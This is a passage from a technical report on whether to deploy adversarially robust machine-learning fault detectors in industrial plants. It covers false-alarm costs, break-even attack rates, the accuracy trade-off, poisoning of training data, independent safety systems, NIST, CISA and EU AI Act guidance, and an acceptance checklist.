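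Two years on, there seems to be no independent replication of the benchmark. *AADMIP* comes from the same researchers and uses the same methods, so its agreement adds little evidence. The closest comparison on Tennessee Eastman data is the earlier one-variable attack by Zhuo and colleagues, who found that adversarial training improved their classifiers' accuracy. Pozdnyakov and colleagues found a loss of 13 points. The two results needn't conflict, because a classifier trained to resist changes to one variable can still rely on the other 51, while one trained to resist changes to every reading has no unaltered readings to rely on. Nobody appears to have run the one-variable attack against the PGD-trained networks, though it is the test most likely to expose a weakness in them.

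Related work now uses other data. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on AI agents that plan maintenance, describes two such studies. One uses an approximate form of adversarial training to defend against time-series versions of FGSM, BIM and PGD. The other combines adversarial training with outlier detection in industrial sensor networks. *ConfGuard* notes that both protect the prediction but neither limits what an agent does with it. Neither study can confirm the Tennessee Eastman figures, which still come from one simulated plant and one team's code.

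## Deciding whether to deploy a defended model

A defence can cost a plant money every day but helps only during an attack. The operator has to compare these frequent small losses with a rare large one, and know what would limit the damage if an attacker fooled the model anyway.

### False alarms per day

A small difference in false-alarm rate can add hours to operators' daily work. A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 86 false alarms a day and a rate of 0.5% produces 432. If an operator spends two minutes on each, the lower rate takes up nearly three hours a day and the higher one more than 14.

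The operator's workload may be smaller because false alarms tend to come in runs. If an average run lasts 20 seconds and the operator treats it as one event, 432 alarms become about 22 events and 86 become about four. Test reports should give the number of alarms and the number of events.

Because attacks are rare, most alarms will be false whether the false-alarm rate is 0.1% or 0.5%. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Australia's Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies, advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. Suppose a plant suffers one ten-minute attack a year and the detector flags 90% of those 600 seconds. One alarm in 59 is genuine at the lower rate, and one in 293 at the higher. Operators may well start to ignore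 such a detector, so a defence that improves recall but adds false alarms could leave the plant less safe.

Running the model alongside the existing alarms gives the best estimate of its false alarm rate, but the trial has to be long. If the model runs for 30 days without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as one every ten days, at 95% confidence.

### How likely an attack must be

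In the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, PGD training lowered one network's clean accuracy from 0.90 to 0.77 but raised its accuracy under the most damaging attack from 0.31 to 0.75. If every wrong diagnosis cost the same, the defended network would make fewer errors overall only if the share of windows under attack, π, satisfied

0.44 × π > 0.13 × (1 − π),

which means π > 23%. No plant is under attack for nearly a quarter of the time. The defence pays only if an error during an attack costs far more than an ordinary one.

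To include costs, let N be the number of faults a year, a the loss of clean accuracy, C_e the cost of an ordinary wrong diagnosis and K the yearly cost of maintaining the defence. Let r be the additional share of attacks that the defence stops, and C_a the damage from a successful attack. The defence pays if the expected number of attacks a year, λ, satisfies

λ > (N · a · C_e + K) / (r · C_a).

The figures below are invented, apart from the 13-point loss and the 44-point gain. The plant has 40 faults a year, an ordinary misdiagnosis costs $5,000 and maintaining the defence costs $10,000 a year.

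| Case | Loss of clean accuracy | Extra attacks stopped | Damage per successful attack | The defence pays if attacks come at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark figures | 13 points | 44% | $2 million | Once in 24 years |
| Smaller loss of clean accuracy | 1 point | 44% | $2 million | Once in 73 years |
| An adaptive attack defeats most of the defence | 13 points | 5% | $2 million | Once in 2.8 years |
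| A separate safety system limits the damage | 13 points | 44% | $100,000 | Once in 1.2 years |

The adaptive test matters as much as clean accuracy because r is in the denominator. A good safety system makes a robust model less valuable, so the operator should decide on the safety system first.

False alarms can be the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a defended anomaly detector. An increase from 86 to 432 a day adds about 126,000 a year. If each takes $2 of an operator's time, the increase costs $252,000 a year. If the defence stops another 40% of attacks that would each cause $2 million of damage, it pays for itself only if such attacks come at least once every 3.2 years.

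Nobody can estimate λ well. It counts only attackers who get into the plant, can alter the readings the model receives, and would fail if the model were right. Report AI 100-2 from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes real evasion attempts against face recognition and phishing detectors, but none of its prominent cases involves a plant. In the phishing case, the attackers used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, not optimised changes. It is more useful to calculate the break-even rate and ask people who know the plant's security whether it is plausible than to estimate λ directly.

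### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much of the accuracy loss is unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued theoretically that some of it is, using an artificial data set with one feature strongly correlated with the label and many weakly correlated ones.

In a hypothetical plant, one sensor indicates the right diagnosis 95% of the time. Another 1,600 readings each average 0.075 during a fault and -0.075 in normal operation, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The mean of all 1,600 has a standard error of 1/√1,600 = 0.025, so its sign gives the right diagnosis 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every reading by 0.15 towards the wrong diagnosis moves the mean equally far to the other side of zero, which reduces the accuracy to about 0.1%. A model that uses only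 the strong sensor stays at 95%, provided a shift of 0.15 can't reverse what that sensor indicates.

Combining the readings more cleverly doesn't help. After the attack, the weak readings during a fault look exactly like those in normal operation. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, a model has to trust the weak readings when they contradict the strong sensor, and under attack they contradict it most of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a model with clean error δ then has a robust accuracy of at most

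δ · p / (1 − p),

where p is the strong feature's accuracy. With p = 0.95, a model with 99% clean accuracy can't exceed 19% robust accuracy, while one with 95% clean accuracy can reach 95%.

This conflict comes from the data, so better training can't remove it, but many data sets may not have it. If every two windows with different diagnoses differ by more than 2ε in at least one reading, an attacker who can change each reading by at most ε can't make them look the same. A classifier that is right on all of them under attack then exists in principle, and any loss of accuracy comes from the training method or a shortage of examples. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* showed that, in linear regression, training on correctly labelled perturbed examples could increase the error without an attack, even when one solution was perfect both with and without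 an attack. Adding unlabelled data removed this increase when the labels had no noise.

In a report, NIST calls the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to evasion inherent, and describes building models that achieve both as an open problem. Vassilev, who co-wrote the report, says in a slide presentation that organisations can't maximise both, so they have to set priorities for each use.

An engineer can check which case applies by finding the most similar window with a different diagnosis for each fault. If a fault changes no reading by more than twice the attacker's budget, adding a sensor that the attacker can't reach will probably help more than further training. If the windows are well separated, more simulated runs may recover some of the lost accuracy. Either way, the decision to deploy should be based on the accuracy loss measured on the actual model.

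### Running the defences on plant hardware

The table assumes that retraining is affordable and that the plant uses a small network like those in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark.

| Defence | Training computation | Model runs per decision | Extra memory on the device | Work after the process drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ten PGD steps | About 11 times ordinary training | 1 | None | Retrain against new attacks and repeat the attack tests |
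| Gaussian augmentation, one fresh copy per window | About the same as ordinary training | 1 | None | Retrain and check the noise in physical units |
| Randomised smoothing, 100 copies | As for Gaussian augmentation | 100 | 7 kB to 0.7 MB | Retrain and recalculate the certified radius |
| Squeezing as preprocessing | None, or one retraining | 1 | A few past readings per sensor | Check that the grid still covers the readings |
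| Squeezing as detection, three squeezers | None, or one retraining | 4 | Squeezed windows and past readings | Set new alarm thresholds |

The model usually takes up more memory than the defence. At four bytes per parameter, the benchmark's smallest network needs about 0.6 MB and its largest 14 MB. A gateway computer can easily hold either, but a small controller with 512 kB can't. Storing each parameter in one byte would reduce the smallest network to about 0.15 MB, but this changes the model, so the evaluator has to repeat the attack tests on the compressed version.

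Xu and Li (2026), in *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks*, suggest dividing detection between devices. Sensor nodes can run simple consistency checks, gateways can compare readings over time and across devices, and central servers can run computationally intensive reconstruction. Xu and Li present feature squeezing as a first screen that needs little computation and so suits resource-limited devices, but they warn that smoothing can erase short critical events in industrial data. They recommend using such checks to select inputs for closer inspection, not to trigger a costly response directly.

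Average running time is a poor basis for choosing hardware because many alarms can arrive at once during an attack, and each may start further checks. Xu and Li therefore recommend measuring worst-case delay and throughput under load. Their review is qualitative and compares no running times. The operator will have to measure delay and energy use because, as Xu and Li note, the original studies rarely report either for specific hardware.

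Drift can also change the size of the attack that a defence covers. If a change in production raises a tank level's standard deviation from 40 mm to 60 mm, an unchanged ε of 0.1 corresponds to 6 mm instead of 4 mm once the new data are standardised. Budgets and noise levels should therefore be stored in physical units and converted again at each retraining.

### Retraining on contaminated data

All three defences assume clean training data, and each retraining gives an attacker another chance to contaminate it. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* measured the effect of contamination on 11 detectors that learn normal operation from SWaT data. The researchers added attack records equal to 1% to 10% of the supposedly normal training data and left the test data unchanged. They chose the records either at random or by their closeness to average normal operation.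 In a third condition, they added noise to some of the normal records.

The table shows six of the 11 detectors, each under the contamination that lowered its F1-score most. Principal component analysis (PCA) reconstructs the readings from a few linear combinations, and an isolation forest flags records that only a few random splits separate from the rest.

| Detector | F1-score, clean training data | F1-score, worst contamination | Training time |
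|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 | 140 s |
| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 | 117 s |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 | 264 s |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 | 17 s |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.77 | 1.5 s |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 4.5 s |

The LSTM autoencoder did best on clean data, but its score fell to 0.44 when randomly chosen attack records equal to 1% of the training data were added. In a week of recordings, 1% is about an hour and 40 minutes. The nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.20, slightly worse than flagging every record, which would score about 0.22 because 12% of the records are attacks.

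The test probably exaggerates the danger from a new attack. For most detectors, the researchers split the records at random, so an injected record could come from the same attack as a test record, only seconds apart. For the LSTM autoencoder, the injected records may even include some from the test period. On the other hand, the researchers set every alarm threshold on clean, labelled data, which a plant with a corrupted archive wouldn't have. The study used one data set and tested none of the three defences, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training would help or harm.

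Adding noise of 0.15 standard deviations to up to 10% of the normal records made little difference. This is mildly reassuring for Gaussian augmentation with noise of that size, although augmentation normally changes far more of the data.

Before each retraining, the operator should hold new data back long enough to compare them with maintenance records and independent measurements. The operator should then test the retrained model on a locked set of recorded attacks never used in training, and keep the old model in service if recall falls. NIST notes that ordinary performance measures usually reveal poisoning that degrades a whole model. Poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs is much harder to find, so the operator should also restrict who can change the training archive and record where its data came from.

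### Protecting the process when the model is wrong

Authenticating measurements makes false readings harder to send. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from each reading and its timestamp, and the receiver rejects any reading whose code doesn't match. This prevents an attacker from altering or replaying readings on the network, but it doesn't stop someone who controls the device that holds the key or who tampers with the instrument. Xu and Li recommend protecting the detector's scores and logs in the same way, since an attacker who falsifies them may be able to change the final decision.

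Physical-invariant checks compare readings with physical laws the process must obey. If the invented tank has a cross-section of 1 m² and its inflow and outflow meters are accurate to ±0.05 m³/h, the meters' errors can add up to 17 mm of level over ten minutes. A level gauge accurate to ±5 mm at both ends of that period adds another 10 mm. A water-balance alarm set at 30 mm would catch a level that suddenly reads 200 mm too high, but not a 4 mm shift. The alarm therefore complements a model trained to withstand small changes. An attacker who can falsify the level and both flows consistently will pass the check, so at least one of the three should be protected from tampering.

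An independent safety system works without the model or the network. For example, a float switch that directly cuts power to the pump stops a tank from overflowing, regardless of what SCADA displays. The switch needs its own sensor and wiring, because a safety controller that reads the same falsified level as the PLC gives no independent protection.

Keeping the model out of the control loop gives people and other equipment time to correct its mistakes. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to have every AI-enabled process revert to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. If a soft sensor has to act on a valve, the controller could let the sensor's estimate move the valve by no more than 5% until a laboratory measurement confirms the estimate.

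Attackers can also exploit the fallback. If a suspicious reading shuts the plant down, an attacker only has to produce one to stop production. Xu and Li suggest taking a redundant measurement and moving to a safe operating mode before considering a shutdown.

### What official texts ask for

NIST's report classifies attacks and defences but sets no requirements. It says researchers need to evaluate defences against strong adaptive attacks, and it names three classes of defence that have proven resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a model mathematically. Feature squeezing and Gaussian augmentation without smoothing are not among them. The report adds that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defence, which is a reason for caution about using feature squeezing as a detector.

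CISA's guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum robust accuracy. CISA advises operators to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models, test AI systems outside production first, and have specialists attack them regularly. It also advises them to log inputs and outputs and set performance limits below which the plant returns to non-AI systems. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the control network, so that the AI system has no permanent connection into it. This limits what an attacker can reach through the model but doesn't stop false readings from reaching it.

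The EU AI Act is binding, but only on systems within its scope. Its *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must state their accuracy levels and the metrics used. The systems must also resist unauthorised attempts to alter their behaviour, with measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article does not set a numerical threshold or prescribe a particular defence.

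These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure. For AI covered by the product legislation in the Act's Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

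Many plant models may fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, reports that the critical-infrastructure category excludes systems used only for cybersecurity, informing operators or optimising performance. A pure intrusion detector would probably be exempt, while a model that protects a water main from excess pressure probably would not. Chemical production isn't among the listed supplies, but a model built into a regulated product could still qualify through Annex I. Because the guidelines are still a draft, a legal opinion on the specific use is advisable.

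### Acceptance checklist

The evidence should come from the exact model, preprocessing and hardware the plant will use. An operator who can't answer the last question shouldn't let the model affect the process at all.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which attacker does the defence have to stop? | A written threat model with the attacker's goal and knowledge, the sensors they can alter, and budgets in physical units |
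| Does the model still recognise every important fault? | Accuracy and detection delay for each fault, with and without the defence, on complete runs kept out of training |
| How many false alarms will operators receive? | Daily counts of alarms and alarm events from a trial of several weeks, including start-ups and set-point changes |
| Does the defence survive an attacker who knows it? | An adaptive test by someone other than the developer, with full settings and the worst result across all attacks |
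| What can an attacker do with one or two sensors? | Results for large changes to each exposed sensor, and to pairs of them, computed over whole recordings |
| How often must attacks occur for the defence to pay? | A break-even calculation with low and high cost estimates that plant managers have checked |
| Can the hardware keep up during an attack? | Peak memory and worst-case delay on the actual device during a burst of alarms |
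| Who can influence the next training set? | Access records, data sources, and the retrained model's results on a locked set of recorded attacks |
| When does drift require a new test? | Written limits for input ranges and error rates, a named person who checks them, and a tested way to restore the old model |
| What protects the plant if the model is wrong or switched off? | A drill with false model outputs, a test of the independent safety system, and a written decision on whether Article 15 applies |
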